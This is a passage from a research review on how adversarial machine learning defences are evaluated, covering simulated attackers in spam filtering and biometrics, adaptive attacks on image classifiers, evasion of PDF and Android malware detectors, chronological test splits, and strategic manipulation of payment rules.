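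The identity check compares a person's face and fingerprint with stored records, gives each a similarity score, and combines the two scores to accept or reject the person. Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks on it using real scores from 517 people. To simulate a perfect fake fingerprint, they replaced an impostor's fingerprint score with a score from the real user. This skipped the hardest part of an attack, which is making a convincing fake. They picked a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. With a perfect fake face, it accepted about 10% of impostors, and with a perfect fake fingerprint about 70%. These figures are good evidence that faking one trait can be enough to fool a system that combines scores this way, contrary to what many designers had believed. They are weaker evidence about actual break-ins, since nobody made a fake, and Biggio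 and colleagues concede that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic.

### How much of the attacker is invented

Three studies with real data differ mainly in how accurately the learner models the simulated attacker. In *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019), the learner has the attacker's exact costs. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018), its estimates of those costs are uncertain but correct on average. Hardt and colleagues deliberately gave the learner a wrong cost function.

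| | Wine quality | Spam with added words | Review spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 4,898 white wines | 4,601 emails | 7,076 short reviews |
| Invented aim | Push every quality score to 0 | Get spam past the filter | Get spam reviews accepted |
| Invented cost | One trade-off value for all wines | 0.5 per added word, against a gain of 5 | Hand-set coefficients for 15 features |
| Learner's error about costs | None | Right on average | Wrong coefficients and wrong form |

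The wine data contain eleven quality indicators and a score from 0 to 10 for each wine. In the invented attack scenario, a brand grades its wines by regression, and a rival breaks into the system and alters the indicators. This is the squared-loss game from the previous section, with the rival aiming for a predicted score of zero for every wine. The rival's trade-off value, c_d, is the inverse of the manipulation cost γ, so a larger c_d means more manipulation. Naveiro and Ríos Insua trained on two thirds of the wines and attacked the rest. The error of ordinary ridge regression rose with c_d, while the error of the adversary-aware model stayed almost constant.

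The formula for the manipulated prediction suggests why this attacker was so easy to resist. With a target of zero, it becomes

$$\frac{w\cdot x}{1+c_d\|w\|^2}$$

The attack divides every wine's prediction by the same number, so it doesn't change the wines' ranking. If c_d‖w‖² is 0.2 for the ordinary model, a wine with an honest prediction of 6 drops to 5. The learner can undo this by multiplying all its weights by 1.38. The honest prediction is then 8.3, and the attack, which grows with the weights, brings it back to 6. Without the penalty on large weights, the learner could fully undo the attack this way whenever c_d‖w‖² is at most 0.25 for the ordinary model. But if the rival never attacks, the corrected model predicts 8.3 for the wine, an error of 2.3 points. Naveiro and Ríos Insua did not test this case, because their learner always knew c_d. Their method allows a different c_d for each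 wine, which would have been a harder test because no single multiplier could then undo the attack.

The spam study drops the assumption that the learner knows the attacker's payoffs and beliefs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues used Spambase, reduced to the presence or absence of 54 words. The attacker can add at most one word to each spam message. When correct and incorrect decisions count equally for both classes, their filter flags a received message x′ if

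$$P(\text{spam})\sum_{x}P(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{spam})\;>\;P(\text{legitimate})\,p(x'\mid\text{legitimate})$$

The sum covers every message x that could have become x′, including x′ itself. P(x → x′) is the learner's estimate of how likely the attacker is to change x into x′. The learner computes it by drawing the attacker's payoffs and beliefs at random many times, working out the best attack for each draw, and counting how often each change occurs.

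In an invented example, spam and legitimate mail are equally common. A certain message has a probability of 0.010 among original spam and 0.002 among legitimate mail. With the word "meeting" added, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.004, so an ordinary filter lets the second message through. If the learner assigns a 90% probability to spammers adding "meeting" to the first message, the probability of the second message among spam after the attack is at least 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.009. Because the classes are equally common, this can be compared directly with 0.004, and the filter flags the message.

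The parameter k measures how uncertain the learner is about the attacker's beliefs. Before choosing a word, the attacker estimates how likely the filter is to flag each version of the message. The learner represents this estimate by a distribution centred on its own best guess. The variance is k times the largest value that keeps the distribution from piling up at 0 and 1. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues tried values of k from 0.01 to 0.9. Accuracy fell as k grew but stayed above 0.9. At k = 0.1, it was 0.919 on attacked mail, compared with 0.761 for naive Bayes. Rios Insua and colleagues report the same figure for naive Bayes under attack.

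The adversary-aware filter even did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail. Naveiro and colleagues point out that the attacker almost never leaves spam unchanged, since a word costs 0.5 and getting through is worth 5. A message without the telltale word is therefore probably legitimate, and the filter wrongly flags only 1.9% of legitimate mail. For naive Bayes the figure is about 6.8%. (The published table has 0.680, which would be incompatible with its accuracy.)

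This gain depends on the attacker being predictable. In the invented case, if the first message is spam, it arrives unaltered only 10% of the time. The left side is then 0.001, which is less than 0.002, so the filter lets the message through. That is the right decision if all spammers adapt as predicted, but otherwise the filter passes spam that naive Bayes would have caught. The comparisons use the adversary-aware filter only on attacked mail, so they don't show how much more spam it passes when nobody attacks.

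Another test varied the attacker's beliefs around the value the learner assumed. When the variation was small, a game-theoretic filter that treated the assumed value as certain did about as well as one that allowed for uncertainty. When the variation was large, the filter that allowed for uncertainty did better, and its accuracy stayed above 0.87 throughout. This is evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps. But the assumed payoffs were still centred on the true ones, so the test doesn't cover a learner that assumes a word cost of 0.5 when the true cost is 5.

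With two added words, the approach also worked on two other email collections, though the results are hard to judge from accuracy alone. The last column below is calculated from the published error rates.

| Emails | Naive Bayes under attack | Adversary-aware filter under attack | Filter that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.724 | 0.904 | 0.606 |
| Enron-Spam | 0.534 | 0.824 | 0.745 |
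| Ling-Spam | 0.800 | 0.958 | 0.833 |

On Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam, naive Bayes missed every attacked spam message and did worse than no filter. The adversary-aware filter did clearly better, but it flagged 13% of the legitimate mail in Enron-Spam, far too much for an email provider. Much of the problem comes from the underlying model, since naive Bayes flagged 28% of the same mail.

Hardt and colleagues went furthest in testing a wrong guess. Their data are 7,076 "tips", short reviews of places on Apontador, half of them spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features, rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1, and assigned it a cost coefficient. A coefficient of 1 means that the feature is costly to increase (the number of followers, for example), −1 that it is costly to decrease (the number of web links), and 0.1 that it is cheap to increase (the number of words). They call these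 values "rather arbitrary". The cost of changing a review from x to y is

$$c(x,y)=\max\{0,\;\alpha\cdot(y-x)\}$$

where α is the list of coefficients. For a cost of this form, the best classifier compares α·x with a threshold. The invented coefficients thus become the classifier's weights, and the 7,076 real reviews determine only the threshold.

The formula applies the lower limit of zero to the total cost, not to each feature, so changes to different features can cancel out. Removing one standard deviation's worth of links adds 1 to a spammer's cost, but losing one standard deviation's worth of followers subtracts 1. A spammer can therefore manipulate any classifier whose weights aren't proportional to α, without limit and at zero cost. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary SVM would do very badly if their model were exactly right, and they consider that comparison unbalanced.

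In the tests, the attacker therefore had a different cost function:

$$c_{\text{true}}(x,y)=(1-\epsilon)\max\{0,\;\alpha\cdot(y-x)\}+\epsilon\,\|x-y\|^2$$

The squared term gives large changes a high cost even when they cancel out in the first term. The learner ignored this term and used coefficients with random errors, but its classifier still beat the SVM, even with only a small amount of gaming. In one set of runs, the angle between the true and assumed coefficients was about 23 degrees, roughly the error a learner would make by treating two easily changed features as hard to change. Mixing the SVM's weights into the assumed costs often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. These results are stronger evidence than the wine or spam results because the learner was wrong about the costs themselves. But the same experimenters set both the true costs and the learner's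 error, and a real spammer's costs could differ in ways that neither formula allows.

All three tests also stop after the attacker's first response. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, object that this ignores whether the operator can notice an attack and recover from it. A classifier that accepts only a narrow range of inputs is hard to evade, but the attacks that do succeed look almost exactly like legitimate inputs, so the operator has trouble detecting them or using them for retraining. A single attack-strength curve would favour this narrow classifier because a looser one lets more attacks through, even though those attacks are easier to spot.

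### Attacks that are too weak

A weak simulated attack overstates robustness, and the size of this error is easy to calculate in the Gaussian worked example. At a strength of 0.5, the rule that expects no attack has a robust accuracy of 0.726. If the tester moves every feature by the same 0.5 but picks the directions at random, the same rule's accuracy is about 0.99. A tester who didn't know the exact optimum couldn't tell from the 0.99 alone that the attack was weak.

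Attacks on neural networks usually follow the slope of the loss, and some defences flatten this slope or make it random. The search then stalls, even though nearby inputs may still fool the network. Evaluators therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence and account for every part of it, including any detector or random step. These can build on attacks that beat earlier defences, but reusing those attacks unchanged is not enough.

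Measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack, even among standard ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes results for an image defence called EMFF. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 86.1% without an attack and between 49.1% and 62.3% under the attacks in the comparison. A researcher who ran only the weakest attack would overstate robust accuracy by about 13 points.

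RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a set of attacks. Some have full access to the network, and others only observe its outputs. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so the tester can't weaken it by accident. According to Croce and colleagues, a large study with AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for almost every defence. Because researchers may start building defences specifically to beat AutoAttack, Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's results look suspicious.

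One warning sign is that an attack with less information does better than one with more. An attacker who knows the whole network could always ignore that knowledge, so a worse result means the search has failed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, checks for a gap of more than 0.15 between the two kinds of attack before it runs the full evaluation.

AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026, but progress seems to have slowed on its best-known task, CIFAR-10 with small changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the RobustBench list for this task, published from 2018 to 2024. *Auto-ART* still describes a 2023 network with a robust accuracy of 70.69% as the state of the art. Bartoldson and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74%, in 2024, which is probably at or near the top because the list that *VanillaBench* used has nothing newer. Even their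 defence fails on about a quarter of the images.

Ranking methods only at 8/255 can also miss a sudden failure at a higher attack strength. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares standard adversarial training, which uses a ten-step attack, with FreeAT, which takes less compute. Under AutoAttack, the standard method scored 47% at 8/255 and FreeAT scored 40%. At 16/255, the standard method still scored 22%, but FreeAT scored zero.

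Some researchers think AutoAttack is too strong to be realistic. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair point about systems that include a detector, but AutoAttack is designed only to fool the classifier, so a high detection rate is expected. In the example from Miller and colleagues, the attacker's best success rate roughly doubled when the attack took the detector into account. The objection therefore relies on an attack that is too weak to test a system with a detector.

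### Altered inputs that match no working object

A simulated attack can also be too strong if the program changes features in ways that a real attacker could not. The Apontador review data include the number of words and the number of distinct words, and the cost function lets a spammer raise the second above the first, which is impossible in a real text. The program can also make the number of links negative. Defending against such changes protects the learner from reviews that nobody could write, and may lead it to discard useful evidence.

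This problem mostly doesn't affect images, since nearly any grid of pixel values is a picture, but it does affect software. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) studies PDF files, some of which carry malicious code. Adding an object to such a file makes it larger, so a feature vector with the extra object and a smaller file size may not match any possible file. Even a tiny change can stop the harmful code from running.

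Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector against altered feature vectors protects it from altered files. They used four versions of published detectors, all support vector machines trained on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files. SL2013 and Hidost use a file's structure, meaning which kinds of objects it contains and how they connect. The two versions of PDFRate use content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. PDFRate-R uses the numbers themselves, while PDFRate-B uses only whether each one is zero.

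The realizable attack was EvadeML, an automated search that alters the files themselves. A variant succeeds only if the detector accepts it and it still behaves maliciously when opened in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running dangerous files. Tong and colleagues ran the search on 100 malicious test files and counted how many never got past the detector.

They strengthened the detectors by retraining. In each round, a program attacked the current detector, added the successful variants to the training data as malicious examples, and trained the detector again. They retrained one version of each detector on variants that EvadeML generated from 40 malicious files, and the other on altered feature vectors. The feature-vector attack penalized the squared size of the change but did not check whether any file could produce the altered vector.

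| Detector | Features | No retraining | Retrained on feature vectors | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087, structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost | 961, structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate-R | 135 numbers, content | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| PDFRate-B | 135 yes/no values, content | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Each percentage point is one file, so the differences between 96% and 100% mean little. The gaps for the structural detectors are much too large to be due to chance. Training on feature vectors helped these detectors a lot, but about a third of the malicious files could still get through. The same method worked completely for PDFRate-R. Results for one set of features don't carry over to another, even when the task and the attack are the same.

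Tong and colleagues were surprised that PDFRate-B succeeded unaided. It reduces each number to zero or nonzero, so changing one nonzero value to another has no effect. This may be why EvadeML failed, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The thresholding step that Schmidt and colleagues used for handwritten digits works in much the same way.

Retraining on feature vectors also made detection worse on unaltered files. Overall performance stayed close to or above 99% on a measure where 100% is perfect, but the loss was larger at the settings that matter most, those that flag less than 1% of harmless files. At these settings, Hidost caught noticeably fewer malicious files. Reducing the penalty on changes, which amounts to assuming a stronger attacker, was a poor way to close the gap because it made SL2013 slightly more robust but clearly worse on unaltered files.

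Telling the learner which features the attacker can't change did help. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious function, such as an object that the harmful code needs to run. They found these features with an algorithm that relates changes in a file to its behaviour. Ordinary statistical selection doesn't find them because it favours features that happen to go with malicious files, such as a missing author name. Those features often reflect only an attacker's laziness and are easy to fix. When the simulated attacker had to leave the conserved features unchanged, training on feature vectors became effective for the structural detectors too.

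The Gaussian worked example shows why such a small correction can matter. At an attack strength of 0.5, the best rule ignores all sixteen weak features and has a robust accuracy of 0.841. If the attacker can't change four of them, a learner who knows this keeps those four at full weight and reaches 0.921. A learner who doesn't know this ignores all sixteen to defend against changes the attacker can't make, and its accuracy is eight percentage points lower.

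The high scores in the last column of the table also have a weakness, because the detectors were trained and tested on the same attack. Tong and colleagues therefore tried several other attacks. Detectors retrained on EvadeML were fragile, whereas those retrained on feature vectors with conserved features held up well against all of them, even attacks that altered the supposedly conserved features. One of these attacks, MalGAN, produced only feature vectors, but Tong and colleagues counted it as realizable because it adds features without removing any. A designer with one working attack program can thus use it to check a defence, but training on that program alone may give the detector little protection against other attacks.

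## Time-ordered data from real attackers

A simulated attack is only as realistic as the program that computes it. If real records are dated, an experimenter can avoid simulation by training a predictor on the oldest records and testing it on later ones, which contain the changes that spammers, fraudsters or malware authors made over time.

These attackers were responding to the filters in use at the time, not to the experimenter's predictor, which had not been deployed. A spammer in 2008 may have dropped a word because a large provider's filter penalised it, and a different filter might have led them to drop a different word. A chronological test therefore measures how well a predictor handles changes that other predictors helped to cause.

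### Four email archives

Brückner and colleagues ran such a test on four archives.

| Archive | Emails | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | 214,839 | April to July 2007 |

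They trained six filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 2,000 emails in each archive, and did this 20 times with different samples. They used the next 2,000 emails for tuning. They then split the rest into 20 consecutive slices and tested every filter on each slice without retraining.

They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged emails that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter flags). If a filter flags 100 emails, 90 of them spam, and there are 120 spam emails in all, its precision is 0.90, its recall 0.75 and its F-measure 0.82.

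Two of the filters, Nash logistic regression and the Nash SVM, assume a spammer who plays the equilibrium of the game. Ordinary logistic regression and an ordinary SVM do not model the spammer. Another SVM has the same smoothed loss function as the Nash SVM but does not model an attacker, which makes it a useful control. The last filter, Invar-SVM, is trained against the worst-case removal of up to 25 words from each spam message.

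Four archives with 20 slices each give 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. Brückner and colleagues counted a win when one filter's F-measure was significantly higher at the 5% level. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash SVM against ordinary SVM | 65 | 2 | 13 |
| Nash SVM against SVM with the same loss | 74 | 2 | 4 |
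| Nash logistic regression against ordinary logistic regression | 59 | 5 | 16 |
| Nash SVM against Invar-SVM | 57 | 3 | 20 |
| Invar-SVM against ordinary SVM | 20 | 30 | 30 |

The Nash filters' lead is too consistent to be an accident of the training samples, and the control rules out the loss function as the reason for it. But the 80 comparisons are far from independent, because the same 20 trained models appear in every slice of an archive. The significance test checks only whether a difference would persist with another sample of old emails, not with another provider or decade. The evidence on other providers and decades consists of four cases, and win counts don't measure the size of the gain in any of them.

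In one of the four cases, TREC 2007, all the methods performed about equally well, with the Nash SVM slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues think this is because the data covers only about three months, in which the mail barely changed. That is plausible, and it fits the clear lead of the Nash filters on the provider's mail, which covers almost three years.

The test setting also favors the Nash filters, because a provider would train on far more than 400 emails and would retrain often. When Brückner and colleagues varied the training set from 50 to 3,200 emails from the provider's archive, the Nash filters' advantage shrank as the set grew. One of the two Nash algorithms also took up to 150 times as long to train as the ordinary methods.

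### A simulated spammer on the same email

In the same paper's "semi-artificial" test, a simulated spammer plays exactly the strategy that the Nash filters assume. The learner trained on 400 old emails, and the spammer altered another 400 from the same period. Each F-measure below is an average over 100 repetitions.

| Filter | Provider, unaltered | Provider, attacked | TREC 2007, unaltered | TREC 2007, attacked |
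|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.980 | 0.955 |
| Nash logistic regression | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| SVM | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.979 | 0.960 |
| Nash SVM | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the attack barely affects Nash logistic regression, but the Nash model scores 3.3 points lower than the ordinary model on unaltered mail and only 1.3 points higher under attack. If a provider faced either unaltered mail or this attack, the attack would have to be more than 70% likely for the Nash model to score higher on average. For the Nash SVM, the threshold is about 60%.

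The simulation may overstate how well the ordinary filters withstand attack, because the simulated spammer responds to the Nash filter. A spammer who targeted an ordinary filter could probably do more damage to it.

The Nash filters were clearly better on the provider's real later mail, although these figures alone might well have led it to keep the ordinary filter. The two tests also disagree on TREC 2007, but in the other direction. The Nash filters significantly outperformed the ordinary ones under the simulated attack, but real spammers changed little in three months, so there was little to protect against. A simulated attack takes effect at once, whatever the date on the email, so it doesn't show how soon a provider would benefit from the protection.

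### Estimating the attacker's costs from recent mail

The learner in a Nash filter has to choose how much weight to give the attacker's penalty for changing messages. A low weight makes changes easy, so it assumes a strong attack. Brückner and colleagues hoped to estimate the weight from the newest mail available before the test period. If spammers had already begun to adapt, the right weight should give the best results on that mail.

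Brückner and colleagues trained on the oldest emails, tried a grid of weights, and scored each on 400 held-out emails drawn from the next 2,000. The attacker's weight had almost no effect on the F-measure on the held-out mail, although the same settings made a much larger difference on the later test mail. The learner's penalty on large filter weights was easier to set, and its estimated value came close to the best in all four archives. They concluded that the attacker's weight is hard to estimate without labelled mail from the test period or other knowledge of the attacker. For the main experiment they fixed the weight at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM, the values that generally did best on the held-out mail, though only slightly.

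The held-out mail was probably so uninformative because spammers had little time to change anything after the training mail was sent. If the provider's mail arrived at a steady rate, the first 4,000 messages cover about 25 days out of nearly three years, so the held-out emails are less than a month newer than the training emails. In TREC 2007, the first 4,000 messages cover about five days. Holding out mail from a year later would give spammers more time to change, but the learner would have to wait a year for it, and the estimate would then describe last year's spammers.

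A provider with an archive therefore faces a single attack strength, but doesn't know what it is and can't use the obvious validation set to find it. Choosing the weight that scores best on the test slices would be cheating, because selecting a model on the test period tunes it to that period (*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, 2026). Brückner and colleagues did not choose the weight this way.

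The cost weight is also a simplification, because Brückner and colleagues treat all senders, honest and abusive, as a single player, so one number stands for thousands of people with different budgets. A follow-up on regression, *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013), replaces the single guess about the attacker's goal with a probability distribution over possible goals. This better reflects the uncertainty about that goal, but someone still has to choose the distribution, and recent mail offers little evidence for choosing it.

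### Spammers' responses and other changes

Email changes for many reasons. Spammers switch to new products, one gang stops and another starts, a mailing list takes up a new topic, and a provider gains customers in another country. Any of these changes will hurt a filter that relies on a few telltale words. Training against a spammer who adds and removes words probably spreads a filter's weight over more words, which would help regardless of why the vocabulary changed. The Nash filters' better results on later mail therefore do not prove that their model of the spammer is right.

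The Nash filters' advantage on later mail is unlikely to come from better learning on small samples, because with the same 400 training emails they mostly did worse than the ordinary filters on unaltered mail from the training period. The advantage must therefore have to do with change in the mail. Having an attacker model is not enough by itself, since Invar-SVM also prepares for altered spam and lost to the ordinary SVM more often than it won. The Nash filters' advantage also shrank with more training mail. Extra emails from the past contain no information about what spammers will do next, so if they can partly replace the attacker model, part of what that model contributed was probably ordinary knowledge about which words to rely on.

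A more direct check would compare the predicted changes with the real ones. On the provider's archive, the equilibrium spammer in Nash logistic regression adds about 22 words to the average spam message and removes about 31, while legitimate mail hardly changes. Brückner and colleagues take the small change in legitimate mail as a sign of realism, since few honest senders write with spam filters in mind. They did not check whether later spam gained or lost the predicted words. It would also help to report missed spam and false alarms separately for each slice, because a filter that does better only on legitimate mail has not predicted how spammers would change.

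Even perfect records of the changes would leave a problem of identification, which a model with one feature makes clear. Suppose a filter puts weight w on a spam word, and spammers pay γδ²/2 to reduce its frequency by δ. They gain wδ from the lower score, so the best reduction is w/γ. If the word's frequency also falls by d for unrelated reasons, the total fall is

$$s=\frac{w}{\gamma}+d$$

With w = 1 and an observed fall of 0.6, the cost parameter γ could be 1.67 with no drift, or so high that spammers did not respond and the whole fall was drift. A second filter with different weights would separate the spammers' response from drift. Suppose a similar group of spammers faces a filter with w = 0.5, and the word's frequency falls by only 0.4. The difference of 0.2 must equal 0.5/γ, so γ is 2.5, and drift accounts for 0.2 in both groups. This works only if drift is the same for both groups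 and each spammer faces one filter, which is hard to arrange when spammers email everybody.

An old archive rarely contains such a comparison. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the learner does not know people's costs and learns by deploying one classifier after another and watching the responses. In *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), the learner may also never see an unmanipulated input, so it has to estimate both the original features and the costs from altered data. And if costs respond to the decision rule, as in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, acting on a correct estimate can make it out of date.

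Drift detection methods do not solve the problem either. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) defines adversarial drift as change that depends on the deployed classifier, and observes that most detection methods assume drift is independent of the classifier. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents what it calls the first detector that can separate the two kinds. It was tested on synthetic streams and on three datasets into which the experimenters had inserted the classifier's influence, because they needed to know which drift was adversarial. Nobody knows this for real malware. As substitutes, *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) uses a loss of accuracy, on the grounds that malware authors change their programs to avoid detection, and a measured shift in the data, but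 neither shows who caused the change.

There is good evidence that some malware authors respond to detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites research which found that developers often check early versions against public detection tools and revise them. It is less clear how much of the total change in malware these revisions account for.

### What random splits hide in malware tests

A chronological split shows how much performance an operator should expect to lose, even when nobody can say why the data changed. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured this loss for Android malware in *TESSERACT*. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and tested two published detectors: DREBIN, a linear SVM, and MaMaDroid, a random forest that uses the order in which an app calls system functions. The scores are F-measures for malware.

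| Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of every family in the training set, so nearly all the malware in the test set resembles programs the detector was trained on. In real use, however, new families keep appearing.

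Pendlebury and colleagues derive three rules. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same time, or the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malware in the test set must be realistic, because an unrealistic share can make a failing detector look accurate. When 90% of its training apps were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.30 on later apps if 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 if 90% were. A detector that labels every app as malware would score 0.18 and 0.95 on the same two mixes.

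To compare detectors over a whole period, they average the score f over N test months, in a measure called the area under time:

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}$$

Here fₖ is the score in month k, and the first and last months count half. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an area of 0.7, the same as one that stays at 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an area of 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32 and a neural network using DREBIN's features 0.64. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. DREBIN did better than the neural network in the first few months and worse afterwards, so the choice between them depends on how soon the operator can retrain.

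The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 probably overstates the effect of time, because cross-validation trains on nine tenths of the data from all three years, while the chronological test trains only on 2014. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) matches the training sizes before comparing random with chronological evaluation. Across 14 datasets with real dates, random evaluation inflated AUC by 0.023 on average. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For credit card fraud, the inflation was 0.12 on a subsample of 20,000 transactions but only 0.013 on the full set of 284,000. It was 0.03 for an electricity market, where nobody is trying to evade a classifier, so performance can evidently decay as much without an attacker as with one.

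### Chronological tests in 2025 and 2026

Following the three rules does not guarantee a sound result. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both follow the rules and cover 2014 to 2018. Five detectors all scored higher on one dataset than on the other. One likely reason is that the easier dataset counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the harder one required at least four. A strict threshold leaves out the malware that evades most antivirus programs, which a test of observed attacks most needs to include.

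Dates are also unreliable, because attackers can change the creation date stored in an app and old malware resurfaces years later. The date when someone first submitted an app to VirusTotal, a public scanning service, is little better. For malware published on Google Play in 2023, Chow and colleagues found that these dates matched the real publication dates no better than random later dates did. They also warn of "temporal luck", a good result that depends on where the experimenter happened to split the data. They found that 95% of the datasets they surveyed violated at least three of their recommendations.

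Newer collections cover more years. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. Detectors in *McNdroid* (2026), trained on apps from 2013, did much worse on apps from 2016 and later than on those from 2014, though the latest years were not always the hardest. The decline was mild in *AsmRAG* (2026), where the F-measure of EMBER, an established detector, fell from 0.948 on malware from mid-2023 to 0.905 on malware from the second half of 2024. The same trained model was tested on every period, so training size can't explain the fall. Retraining helps, but the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

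*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports that its model's AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on a later test period. Average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. The share of illicit transactions also fell, which by itself lowers average precision, so AUC is the better guide to how much the model's performance declined. Research on phishing is less advanced. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) reviews studies of detectors that report accuracies of 97% or more, and notes that they do not consider how phishing evolves.

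Researchers still tend to test for drift and for simulated attacks separately. The benchmark in *DeepTrust* (2025) scores them in different tracks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that drift-adaptive detectors had been tested only for clean accuracy, and finds that defences against one kind of simulated attack gave no protection against another. *REPLICANT* (2026) found that adaptation to drift and robustness to simulated attacks were largely unrelated over three years of malware data. The Nash filters, which were trained against a simulated spammer and then did better on years of real mail, may therefore be an exception, and designers cannot count on robustness training to slow a detector's decline.

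## Experiments with people rewarded for manipulation

An experimenter who pays people to change their behaviour can observe the same people with and without the incentive, which is not possible with an email archive. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya for *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They also tested their method in a simulation, so the synthetic and field results can be compared directly.

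### The cost model and the robust rule

A policymaker wants to pay each person an amount y that depends on what the person is like, but sees only behaviour, such as calls and texts. The payment rule is linear, β₀ + β·x. People know the rule and can change their natural behaviour x by δ. The cost of the change is quadratic, so person i solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\beta\cdot(x_i+\delta)-\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}C_i\,\delta\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \delta_i^*=C_i^{-1}\beta$$

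The matrix Cᵢ measures how hard it is for a person to change each behaviour, alone or together with others. It equals a common matrix C divided by the person's gaming ability gᵢ. With a single behaviour, the change is gᵢβ/c, so doubling the payment doubles the response. Because there is no threshold to reach, everybody responds at least a little, unlike the families buying books.

The robust rule is the one that fits best after people have responded to it:

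$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\;\frac1N\sum_i\Big[y_i-\beta_0-\beta\cdot\big(x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta\big)\Big]^2$$

Without the term Cᵢ⁻¹β, this is ordinary least squares. If everyone had the same gaming ability, manipulation would raise every score by the same amount, and a lower β₀ would cancel it. The remaining harm comes from differences in gaming ability, because a high score can then belong to either a deserving person or a skilled manipulator.

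### A simulation chosen to make standard methods fail

The simulation has three behaviours. The first largely determines the right payment, with a weight of 3 compared with 0.1 for each of the others, but it is also the easiest to change. Some people find manipulation ten times as easy as others do. Björkegren and colleagues say they chose this example to show how standard approaches can fail. The last row of the table is calculated from their settings.

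| Rule | Squared loss, no manipulation | Squared loss, manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained 3 times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Robust rule, correct costs | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Robust rule, wrong costs | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| Same payment for everyone | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Least squares does about 400 times worse than a rule that ignores behaviour altogether. With wrong costs, the robust rule does far better than least squares but slightly worse than ignoring behaviour. Two moderate mistakes in the costs were enough to remove the whole benefit of using the data. Manipulation was assumed to cost twice as much as it did, and the cost of changing one behaviour was assumed not to depend on the others.

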